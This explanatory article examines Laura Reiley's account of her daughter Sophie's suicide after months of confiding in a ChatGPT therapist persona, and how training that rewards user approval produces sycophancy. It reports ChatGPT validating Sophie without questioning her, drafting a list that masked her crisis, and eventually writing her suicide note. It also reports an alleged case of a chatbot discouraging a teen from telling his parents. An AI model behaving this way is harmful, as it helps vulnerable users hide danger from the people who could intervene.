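# Laura Reiley on how an agreeable chatbot can help a person hide a crisis

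## Laura Reiley's account of her daughter and ChatGPT

Laura Reiley is an American journalist whose only child, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. In August of that year Reiley wrote about the death in The New York Times, in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). For months Sophie had confided in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and had typed things to it that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Reiley does not argue that the chatbot caused the suicide. She argues that it made it easier for Sophie to hide how ill she was. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour.)

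Reiley has been a journalist for 32 years, mostly writing about food. She was a Pulitzer finalist for her restaurant reviews in the Tampa Bay Times, including a series on the false claims of farm-to-table restaurants, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. She later covered the business of food for The Washington Post and now writes about science at Cornell University, according to Ambrook's profile, *Laura Reiley*. She called herself "an utter amateur" on AI and mental health when she spoke to the podcast host Stephanie Hepburn in March 2026, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*.

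Reiley did not learn of the conversations until July 2025, five months after Sophie's death. She and Sophie's best friend had already gone through texts, journals and voice memos for an explanation and found none. The friend then asked to look at Sophie's laptop once more and opened the ChatGPT history, which Reiley had not thought to check.

### The months before Sophie's death

Sophie worked in public health policy in Washington. She left her job in May 2024 and spent the summer travelling. At that time she used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as recipes, work emails and a training plan for a mountain climb. Reiley told Hepburn that Sophie's questions drifted from fitness to self-help, and then to what was wrong with her.

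Around October 2024, Sophie copied a persona prompt from Reddit, Reiley told The Times in *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). A persona prompt is text that a user pastes into a chatbot to make it play a role, such as a girlfriend or a financial adviser. Sophie's prompt made ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry. Harry was general-purpose ChatGPT following a page of instructions, with no clinician or specialised product involved. Reiley recalled in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note* that one instruction was to keep what Sophie said confidential.

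In the same month, Sophie told her mother that she was anxious and sleeping badly. Her parents attributed this to her unsuccessful job search. Chatterjee (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, that Sophie first used the word "depression" with them at Thanksgiving, in late November. Around the beginning of that month, she had already told ChatGPT that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving, and that she did not want to, because of what it would do to her family.

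Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Reiley tends to use the term more narrowly, for a wish to be dead without a plan. She treats a stated date for suicide differently, because a human therapist who heard one would have to bring in someone able to intervene. Disclosure is telling another person about suicidal thoughts, and concealment is deliberately withholding or understating them. By that definition, the November message was not a disclosure, since no person received it. Reiley makes the same point in The Times, where she objects to the chatbot praising Sophie's bravery for writing about her suicidal thoughts. Sophie, she writes, "was not brave because she was not telling a person".

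On the night of 14 December, Reiley's daughter telephoned her parents and told them she was suicidal. They drove to fetch her, and she moved back into their home in Ithaca, New York. In the weeks that followed she volunteered, took a class and got up every morning, while doctors kept looking for a hormonal cause of her physical symptoms. Her parents thought she was recovering, but she died on 4 February 2025.

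### What Reiley claims

In the central passage of her New York Times essay, Reiley wrote that Harry "didn't kill Sophie", but that A.I. "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". She added that ChatGPT "helped her build a black box", which made it harder for the people around Sophie to see how severe her distress was. A black box is a device whose workings nobody can see from outside. Reiley applies the phrase to her daughter, though writers on AI usually apply it to the models.

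Laura Reiley writes that the impulse to hide was her daughter Sophie's and that the chatbot served it. Summaries tend to blur this narrow claim. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI harms, describes Reiley's essay as linking the suicide to sustained use of the chatbot. Reiley describes three ways the chatbot helped with concealment, and the quality of the evidence for each is quite different.

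Reiley describes the manner of ChatGPT's replies as agreeability, a habit of affirming and accommodating the user. This includes what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or good for them. She told RNZ about messages in which Sophie listed a loving family, good friends, money and physical health, and then repeated that she would take her own life. Reiley said a therapist would have stopped there and asked what was so badly broken, which ChatGPT did not do. In the replies Reiley printed in her essay, ChatGPT mostly expresses sympathy and suggests a next step, and it never tells Sophie that her harsh view of herself is correct. But Sophie believed that she had ruined a fortunate life and that people were disappointed in her, and Reiley told Hepburn that answering such a belief with "that must be very hard for you" essentially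 confirms it. This is an interpretation of tone, and a reader could reasonably disagree with it.

The chatbot also gave Sophie somewhere private to express her worst thoughts. Reiley calls this a "release valve" that let her daughter keep her secret. Sophie wrote in the log that she was not being truthful with her therapist, that she had told nobody about her suicidal ideation and that she did not intend to. This confirms that she was hiding her crisis, but not that ChatGPT helped her keep hiding it. ChatGPT's suggestions began with professional help, and it answered the November message by telling her to reach out to someone at once. (Scripps News, an American news service, reported that the program appeared to have withheld referrals to outside help, which does not fit these excerpts.) Reiley's argument therefore has to be that having a listener made silence easier to bear, whatever the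 listener recommended. She also suspects that Sophie feared what a therapist might do, such as having her committed to hospital, though that fear would have existed without ChatGPT.

Sophie also had ChatGPT draft or revise some of what her family read, including a list of daily habits and her final note. In Sy, Fecteau and Bloom's *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*, for the American programme PBS NewsHour, Reiley compared this help to an Instagram filter that made her daughter look more put together than she was. Of the three, it is the easiest to check, because the drafts are in the log and the family had the finished texts.

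### How much her parents and her therapist knew

According to Reiley's essay, both parents knew from 14 December that their daughter Sophie had been suicidal, because she had told them. This contradicts the account from Scripps News, which opened its report by stating that nobody knew Sophie was considering suicide and quoted Reiley as saying that no one at any point had thought her at risk of harming herself.

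Sophie's parents did not know how serious her crisis was, or that it was still going on. Sophie presented it as something that had passed. According to The New York Times, her first concern was to reassure them that they did not have to worry, and she said she was committed to living. Reiley told The Times that they had "no inkling" of an ongoing struggle. This is consistent with her other statements, because the parents knew about an episode but took it for an exception. Sophie's father is a psychologist who studies depression, so they did not miss it for lack of expertise. Reiley says they believed Sophie because she had no history of mental illness, which made the composed front she showed them plausible, and because she was very persuasive.

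The December call is mixed evidence for Reiley's claim. Sophie told her parents about the crisis after some two months of confiding in Harry, so the chatbot cannot have prevented disclosure entirely. As Reiley described the call to Hepburn, Sophie also played the crisis down in her own words, calling it a passing thought and saying she was fine. Reiley can still make the more modest claim that ChatGPT helped Sophie keep up an appearance she could already produce by herself.

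According to Reiley, who repeated this to Chatterjee, the therapist had no idea that Sophie was suicidal. Sophie's messages about not being truthful support this, at least for the time when she wrote them. It is hard to say which clinician the messages concern, because Reiley wrote of "therapists" in the essay but speaks of one therapist in interviews, and Sophie's parents helped her find a local one after she moved home. Chatterjee does not report whether anyone told the therapist about the night of 14 December, and the broadcast includes no comment from the therapist.

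### Reiley's statements about cause

Reiley has never said that ChatGPT caused the death. Within days of the essay, she told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in *The real-life dangers of AI therapy* that she did not blame the chatbot, though it enraged her that ChatGPT, rather than her daughter's parents or therapist, had been "the receptacle for her deepest thoughts". In September 2025 she again told The Times that she was not blaming AI, but said that a product that may harm millions of vulnerable users is faulty. On 7 October, Sy and colleagues reported that she did not know for sure whether ChatGPT had contributed to the death, but was sure it had made the extent of her daughter's pain "much harder" for the family to understand.

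Reiley has become more confident about what would have happened without the chatbot. In late October 2025, she told Scripps News that "we won't and can't know" whether Sophie would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person. In the NPR broadcast of July 2026, she told Chatterjee that if Sophie had not been using ChatGPT regularly, more of her feelings would probably have spilled over into her dealings with other people, and "she might be alive today".

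The two statements are logically compatible, since a person can think something likely while admitting that nobody can know it. In the later one, Reiley thinks it likely that more would have come out, but only possible that this would have saved her daughter's life. Still, the emphasis changed in nine months from what is unknowable to what is probable, and the broadcast contains no new fact about Sophie that would explain the change. Reiley may have thought about it for longer and talked to more clinicians and bereaved families. The evidence in this single case supports only the October wording, because a log of what Sophie told a chatbot cannot show what she would have told her mother if the chatbot had not been there.

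Reiley has campaigned for safeguards, including a way to alert a person who could intervene. In April 2026 she argued for a transparent regulatory system in *Chatbots, Mental Health, and Suicide*, an episode of the Johns Hopkins podcast Public Health On Call. She told The Times that she did not intend to take legal action against OpenAI, unlike the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. She expects AI to do "probably more good than harm", provided that people bring the harm under control quickly, and she thinks it could become a useful therapeutic tool if mental health professionals help to set the standards.

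### The chat log as a source

Nearly everything outsiders know about the conversations comes from a log of nearly 1,800 pages that Reiley gave to NPR. Neither she nor NPR has published it in full, so readers have only the excerpts that she and a handful of reporters chose. The same few messages recur across accounts: the plan for after Thanksgiving, the "anxiety spiral" and the praise for bravery. Their wording varies. The New York Times printed the praise as "I want to acknowledge how brave you are for sharing this", and an actor read the same words on NPR, but Reiley has given looser versions from memory in interviews. The printed wording is safer to rely on.

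The messages are undated, so although Reiley could follow her daughter's decline through them, she had to infer from their content when each was written. That is why she places the November message only "sometime around early November". The missing dates matter most for Sophie's statement that she had told nobody and did not plan to. It was true if she typed it in the autumn, before the December call, but false if she typed it in January, in which case it would itself be a sign of how she presented things.

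Readers also can't tell from a few dozen lines of excerpts how often ChatGPT recommended a therapist or a crisis line, how often it questioned Sophie's beliefs, or whether its replies changed over the months. The charge that it was agreeable depends on this information.

Two people outside the family who have had the log assessed it somewhat differently. Chatterjee judged that the advice on anxiety was reasonable and listed evidence-based steps, though she could not establish whether Sophie had followed it. She shared the log with Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit. Whiteside thought that ChatGPT had responded to Sophie's requests and not necessarily to the state of mind behind them, and that it had missed a chance to show Sophie that other people had been in her situation and had found someone to trust. Her criticism is close to Reiley's, and she has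 no stake in the family's story, but Chatterjee does not report how many of the 1,800 pages Whiteside read.

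## Why chatbots tend to agree, and what OpenAI's 2025 rollback showed

The published excerpts can't show how often ChatGPT agreed with Sophie Rottenberg, but outsiders can find out why chatbots tend to agree with their users. OpenAI has described how it trains ChatGPT, and in the spring of 2025 it had to explain publicly how that training had gone wrong.

### How training rewards agreement

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training the model on a very large body of text, developers train it further to shape how it replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts this stage with examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with reward signals.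 OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

OpenAI trains its models using several signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. User ratings are a sensible signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people who are upset may prefer a reply that comforts them to one that questions them. If they rate comforting replies higher, the model learns to give more of them, including to people who needed to be questioned.

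The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user writes that all her friends are tired of her. A challenging reply asks what makes her think so, and scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on user approval. A soothing reply says only how painful that must be, and scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If *w* is the weight on approval, each reply's total is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

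The challenging reply scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (0.72 to 0.66), and the soothing reply scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (0.75 to 0.60). They tie when *w* is about 0.29. The replies and the users' opinions of them stay the same, so a developer could turn a questioning chatbot into a soothing one by changing only *w*. Real training involves many more signals, and OpenAI has not published their weights.

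Some evidence for this mechanism predates Sophie's chats. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested preference models on 266 common misconceptions. These models predict which reply people would choose, and their predictions can supply the reward in training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that the models often scored a well-written reply affirming the user's misconception higher than a more accurate one.

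User approval also affects which versions OpenAI releases. After training a new version, the company tests it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their usage patterns. A version that people find pleasant has an advantage in these tests, whatever signals OpenAI used to train it.

Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, attributed chatbots' flattery to a business model that keeps users engaged for as long as possible. Wright's explanation appears in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which carried NPR's written report on the log. OpenAI considered usage patterns in its release tests, which gives this explanation some support. But a model can become agreeable without any plan to hold people's attention, because people rate agreeable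 replies more highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had updated it several times before it released another update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon posted strange replies. Georgetown Law collected several, including one to a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

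On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model ahead of a user's messages. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

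In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the invented example, this would make the soothing reply more likely.

This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own product, and it did not single out one cause. OpenAI thought that changes to memory and the use of fresher training data might have contributed. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message, or written instructions to the model, that had unintended effects. The thumbs ratings are therefore a likely contributor, but some of the problem may have come from instructions that OpenAI could change overnight.

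OpenAI's pre-launch tests had mostly looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

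OpenAI did test how its models answered questions about suicide. Such a test can catch a dangerous answer, but it is less suited to catching a model that recommends a crisis line when suicide comes up and agrees too readily in the rest of the conversation, which is roughly what Reiley describes.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user ratings are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and favour long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. According to a Georgetown Law brief, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent check of them by the end of July 2025. The brief also lists departures of safety staff and cuts in testing time before the launch, but connects them to this update mainly by timing.

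### The versions available to Sophie

Sophie died eleven weeks before the April update, so the update cannot explain anything in her chats. Reiley never mentions the rollback in her New York Times essay, but she does write of AI's tendency to value "short-term user satisfaction over truthfulness", which is close to OpenAI's own explanation from that spring. A reader who knows about the rollback could easily get the dates wrong and assume that the update affected Sophie's chats.

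OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the earlier versions. When Sophie began using the Harry prompt, around October 2024, GPT-4o had last been updated on 3 September. Paying users received another update on 20 November, which OpenAI said made the model's writing more natural and "audience-aware". One more followed on 29 January 2025, six days before Sophie died. OpenAI also offered other models in those months, including the smaller GPT-4o mini. Neither Reiley's essay nor NPR's written report names the model Sophie used, so readers can't tell which version produced a particular reply.

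OpenAI does not mention sycophancy in its notes on these updates. But in its entry for 12 August 2024, it announced a version of GPT-4o that "ChatGPT users tend to prefer" and admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the replies differed. So about two months before Sophie set up Harry, OpenAI was already choosing versions partly by what users liked, without being able to specify what that was.

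OpenAI's posts about the rollback said that the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, something was already pushing towards sycophancy before April. OpenAI also admitted that it had discussed the risk "for a while", so the problem was not new to it. But it gave no dates, so this does not establish what the company knew in the autumn of 2024.

The same mechanism may well have affected the versions of ChatGPT Sophie could have used. But OpenAI withdrew the April update because it was noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor, and the versions from the previous autumn may have been much milder. The notorious examples from that update are therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT treated her.

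### Agreement and obedience

A chatbot may also go along with a user because the user has told it to. Developers want chatbots to follow instructions, since one that ignored requests would be useless. This differs from trained agreement, which appears without anyone asking for it, but Reiley's word "agreeability" covers both.

Sophie's persona prompt contained instructions of this kind. According to Scripps News, it included a request for privacy and an instruction not to refer her to mental health professionals or outside resources. But ChatGPT went against that instruction in at least one reply, printed by MPR News, which recommended a therapist or counsellor, suggested asking a doctor about medication, and gave the number of the 988 crisis line.

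Harry would have kept what Sophie said private even if she hadn't asked, because ChatGPT did not then offer a way to alert someone the user trusted. OpenAI added one in May 2026. The prompt may have changed the tone, since a model in the role of a personal therapist will probably write more warmly than one that has just revised a cover letter. Some of what Reiley calls agreeability could therefore come from the role Sophie assigned, and the published excerpts give no way to separate that from the effect of training.

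The two behaviours also need different remedies. Reducing the weight on user approval might make a chatbot question people more, but it would not stop it from adopting a persona or polishing a text on request. After the rollback, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, which helps someone who wants a confidant that never objects as much as it helps someone who dislikes flattery.

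OpenAI has since written rules about when its models should obey users. Its *Model Release Notes* describe changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. The September 2025 version ranks a user's instructions below those of OpenAI and of developers who build on its models. A December 2025 update directs the models to refuse to take part in "any efforts to conceal harm", but that rule is part of a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17, and Sophie was 29.

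### Experiments on social sycophancy

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether a model would endorse a false statement, such as a wrong answer in arithmetic. Sophie's chats are closer to social sycophancy, which means affirming the user personally, including their actions, their view of a situation and their self-image. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common social sycophancy is and how it affects people.

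Researchers gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements and checked how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, yet the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. On statements describing harmful acts, such as deception or self-harm, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

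Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their conduct. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the average difference between those who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

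| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, as one would expect, since people know more about their own lives than about an imagined case, but they were still substantial for one short conversation. Participants also preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more likely to want to return to the same source for similar questions. This directly supports the training mechanism, because people gave higher ratings to replies that had made them less willing to mend a relationship.

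Whether the reply endorsed people's conduct affected how strongly they felt in the right and wanted to make amends, but a warm, human-like style made no significant difference. This finding fits poorly with Reiley's criticism, which is partly about tone. In the excerpts she printed, ChatGPT is very warm but does not endorse her daughter's plans.

Sophie also saw herself differently from the participants. They were told they were right and became surer of it, whereas she thought she had ruined a fortunate life. Flattering her would have meant contradicting her. For example, Cheng and colleagues count a model as sycophantic if it tells a user who admits to having done wrong that they did what was right for them. Reiley complains of nearly the reverse, that ChatGPT left Sophie's bleak account unchallenged.

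One finding from the research does favour her reading. People often took neutral replies as quiet approval, so the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a user who states a belief and asks what to do. A model that offers suggestions without questioning the belief may seem to accept it. Much of what Reiley quotes from Harry follows that pattern.

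However, the participants were discussing ordinary quarrels, and the researchers chose low-stakes ones for the live chats to avoid distressing anyone. They measured what people intended to do immediately afterwards, but not whether people kept secrets from their families. The drop in willingness to apologise therefore does not show that people would be less willing to disclose suicidal thoughts.

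It may be difficult to remove a chatbot's sycophancy without also removing its kindness. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their ratings of sycophancy were consistently linked with their ratings of empathy. They tended to dislike obsequious replies but associated excitement, another component of the scale, with favourable impressions. A developer who asks users what they like can't tell from a thumbs-up whether they liked the empathy or the flattery.

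### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its successor, GPT-5, appears to flatter less. Kirgis and colleagues held simulated 20-turn conversations with both models and scored the replies for sycophancy, mainly overt praise, with intensities from 1 to 3. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in the ChatGPT interface and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

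A chatbot that praises users less does not necessarily challenge them more. In a November 2026 study, Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Reddit posts about quarrels, like those Cheng and colleagues had used. They collected 57,000 replies, some through the consumer apps and the rest through the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. For 1,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, they used another model to check whether each reply affirmed the poster's perspective, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing of the events.

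A test of consistency used another 1,000 quarrels. Each model read every quarrel twice, once from each side, and decided each time whether the person asking was at fault. A model that told both people they weren't at fault was siding with whoever asked.

The consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces, with the odds of a sycophantic reply up to 7.56 times as high. DeepSeek was a large exception, clearing both sides of blame in 43% of quarrels in its app and 82.3% through its programming interface. In a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies had relied mainly on programming interfaces. Much of the published research may therefore understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

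Accepting the user's framing is the behaviour closest to what Reiley describes. These tests also count some replies that a good friend might give, such as telling a jealous husband that his feelings are natural. A therapist would call that validation and might follow it with a hard question. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirming, softening and going along with a user's framing can each be appropriate in some contexts. It is much harder to defend telling both sides of the same quarrel that they are not at fault.

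OpenAI has made a similar distinction in its Model Spec since October 2025. Models should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas, and avoid language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health in an addendum to its GPT-5 documentation. These tests check whether a reply breaks the company's rules, so a reply could pass without challenging someone who needs to be challenged.

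Anthropic's own assessments are fairly favourable. It reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, the version Klem and Peters tested, though it adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. The same model can score differently on a mental health test and a sycophancy test, or on two sycophancy tests. Klem and Peters cite two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the one that measured agreement with factual claims and the least on the one that measured social sycophancy.

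## How the chatbot's replies and drafts could hide a crisis

Most of what ChatGPT wrote to Sophie Rottenberg stayed in the chat, so those replies could hide her crisis only by making her less likely to tell other people about it. But her family read two texts that ChatGPT had worked on, a self-care list and her final note.

### Comfort without questions

When Sophie wrote that she felt awful that day, ChatGPT said it was sorry, told her it was okay for some days to feel heavier, and asked what was weighing on her. When she couldn't get out of an anxiety spiral, it suggested they slow down and take a small step together. She told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing, and asked what to do. According to The New York Times, ChatGPT called her brave for sharing this and gave her a long plan that began with professional support. Her parents and therapist saw none of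 these messages.

Reiley objects to the praise because Sophie, in confiding in ChatGPT, was telling no one. A therapist has good reason to praise a patient for admitting suicidal thoughts, because the patient may then speak up again to someone who can act. ChatGPT gave the same praise but could not act. In another reply, printed in NPR's written report, it told Sophie that opening up was courageous and showed that she wanted a way out of her pain. The praise could have encouraged her to seek help, since the first reply went on to recommend a therapist and a crisis line, but she could also have taken it to mean that she had already done the difficult part.

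A chatbot can validate a person's feelings, acknowledging that they are real and understandable, without endorsing the belief behind them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply that does this. The user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says it takes this seriously because the user is clearly scared, and then states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts.

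Sophie's beliefs were harder to answer. Whether someone has ruined a fortunate life is a matter of judgement, and a chatbot would know too little about her to deny it convincingly. It might do better to ask, as Reiley suggests, what Sophie had done to deserve "such a harsh sentence". The chatbot would then accept that she felt condemned but ask for her evidence. In the printed excerpts, ChatGPT asks Sophie to describe her distress but never asks whether her view of herself is true.

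Reiley hears "that must be very hard for you" as agreement, and the ambiguity of "that" helps explain why. It can refer to the feeling of having disappointed everyone or to the fact of having disappointed them. Someone who believes they have disappointed everyone may hear the sentence as confirmation, while a reader who knows that nobody was disappointed in Sophie hears only sympathy. Cheng and colleagues observed that people often take neutral replies as quiet approval, which makes Reiley's reading more plausible. However, therapists also say such things, often just before a question, so a single sentence is weak evidence. Reiley was also paraphrasing, since the replies in her essay are sympathetic but none contains that sentence.

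Comfort from a chatbot may also do some good. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), a mostly critical editorial in a psychiatry journal, cites a randomised trial in which users of a therapy chatbot called Therabot had a significantly greater reduction in depressive symptoms than people on a waiting list. Sophie used a general-purpose chatbot, so the trial does not show that Harry helped her, but it does give a reason not to assume that sympathetic replies are harmful in themselves.

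### Advice that left the secret alone

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who examined the log for NPR, thought that Sophie's secrecy towards her therapist and everyone else "really warranted an exploration of why". She said ChatGPT didn't explore Sophie's reasons or help her find a way to tell her therapist or parents.

Whiteside thought ChatGPT had responded more to Sophie's requests than to her state of mind. With a patient she knew to be suicidal, Whiteside would discuss the suicidal thoughts first. She would ask what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it, because the answers show what triggers them. Whiteside also saw shame in Sophie's messages, and ChatGPT did not recognise or question it. Shame could explain the secrecy. Reiley told NPR that her daughter had always been successful and saw falling apart as evidence of failure.

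ChatGPT did give Sophie sound advice. It recommended professional help and a safety plan covering her triggers, ways of coping and people to contact. It also advised her to limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) quotes Whiteside, who counts such limits among the most effective ways to prevent suicide.

ChatGPT advised Sophie to talk to a therapist, but she already had one and was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her. The advice did not address that. ChatGPT could have asked what Sophie feared would happen if she told her therapist the truth, or offered to help her plan the conversation. The messages are undated, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT gave the advice before or after she mentioned the therapist. Whiteside told Frances that chatbots should act as bridges to other people. She wants a chatbot to decline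 the role when a user sets it up as a therapist, and to help the user work out whom to talk to.

Reiley suspects Sophie found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came in bullet points. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that any suggestion is enough. She told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk and arrange care.

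ChatGPT also answered Sophie's repeated questions about psychiatric drugs, sleep medication and supplements. Reiley was furious that it responded as if it were a qualified professional, though she acknowledges that her daughter asked for the advice. The answers may also have helped Sophie hide her crisis by sparing her some conversations with doctors, who could have asked how she was doing. NPR does not report whether she also asked her doctors.

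Whiteside is one of the few specialists to have seen the log, but she already had a view of the case. She had cited Reiley's essay in her interview with Frances eight months before NPR's broadcast, and her coalition had written to OpenAI and other companies demanding stronger safeguards. She also judges ChatGPT by what a good therapist would do, and by that standard it missed a chance to bring Sophie's secret into the open. Missing that chance is different from helping her keep the secret, and nothing in the published excerpts suggests that ChatGPT coached Sophie on what to tell her therapist.

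Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT actively dissuaded him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their allegation remains unproven. In Sophie's case, ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone. The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge grouped their case with 12 others in January 2026. In October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers expected four new suits to join the proceeding. The litigation could last years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims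 multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

### The self-care list

After Sophie moved back home, her parents asked her to list the things she would do for herself each day. She came back with what Reiley described to The Times as a "beautiful list", sensible and well thought out. Her parents concluded that she had put work into it and was thinking clearly. Months later, they learned from the log that ChatGPT had written it. Reiley says the list only kept them from recognising how serious the crisis was.

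Her parents' conclusion was reasonable. Depression often makes it hard to concentrate, so a good plan is normally some evidence of recovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people who are recovering could write such a plan, but only 30% of people in a severe crisis could. A recovering person would then be three times as likely to write one as a person in crisis. If everyone has a chatbot to write it, both figures may be about 90%, and the plan no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. A chatbot can therefore hide a crisis without flattering anyone or giving bad advice.

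It is hard to know how much the list mattered. Sophie's parents also saw her get up every day, volunteer and go to a class, and ChatGPT did none of that for her. Some of the list's ideas may have been hers. Early that autumn, she had asked ChatGPT for a morning routine and named most of its parts herself, including morning light and drinking water, the same two habits Reiley gives as examples of what the list was for. ChatGPT may therefore have contributed mainly the organisation and fluent wording, but these probably made the list look like the work of someone thinking clearly.

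### The final note

Accounts differ on how much of Sophie's final note ChatGPT wrote. Reiley writes in her essay that Sophie asked Harry to improve it. She told The Times that her daughter had taken thoughts that sounded more like her and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them in a way that would hurt her parents less. Chatterjee reports that ChatGPT refused twice to write the note and then wrote it. All three may be describing the same exchange, since turning rough thoughts into a letter could be called either rewriting or writing. Only the unpublished log could show how much of Sophie's own text survived.

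The note is weaker evidence of concealment than the list. Sophie's parents read it only after her death, so it can't have misled them while they could still help. They also found it flat and unlike her, a clue they didn't have with the list because a list of daily habits has little voice to recognise. Sophie's request for the note was an unmistakable warning, and ChatGPT's more serious failure was that it eventually handled the request as a writing task.

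The list does not fit the definition of sycophancy well. It contained healthy habits, and ChatGPT would probably have suggested much the same to anyone who asked. The help was ordinary, but the list misled the people who read it. The note fits the definition better, because ChatGPT went along with a request that went against Sophie's most basic interests. But a model with no tendency to flatter could make the same mistake if it treated the request as routine editing.

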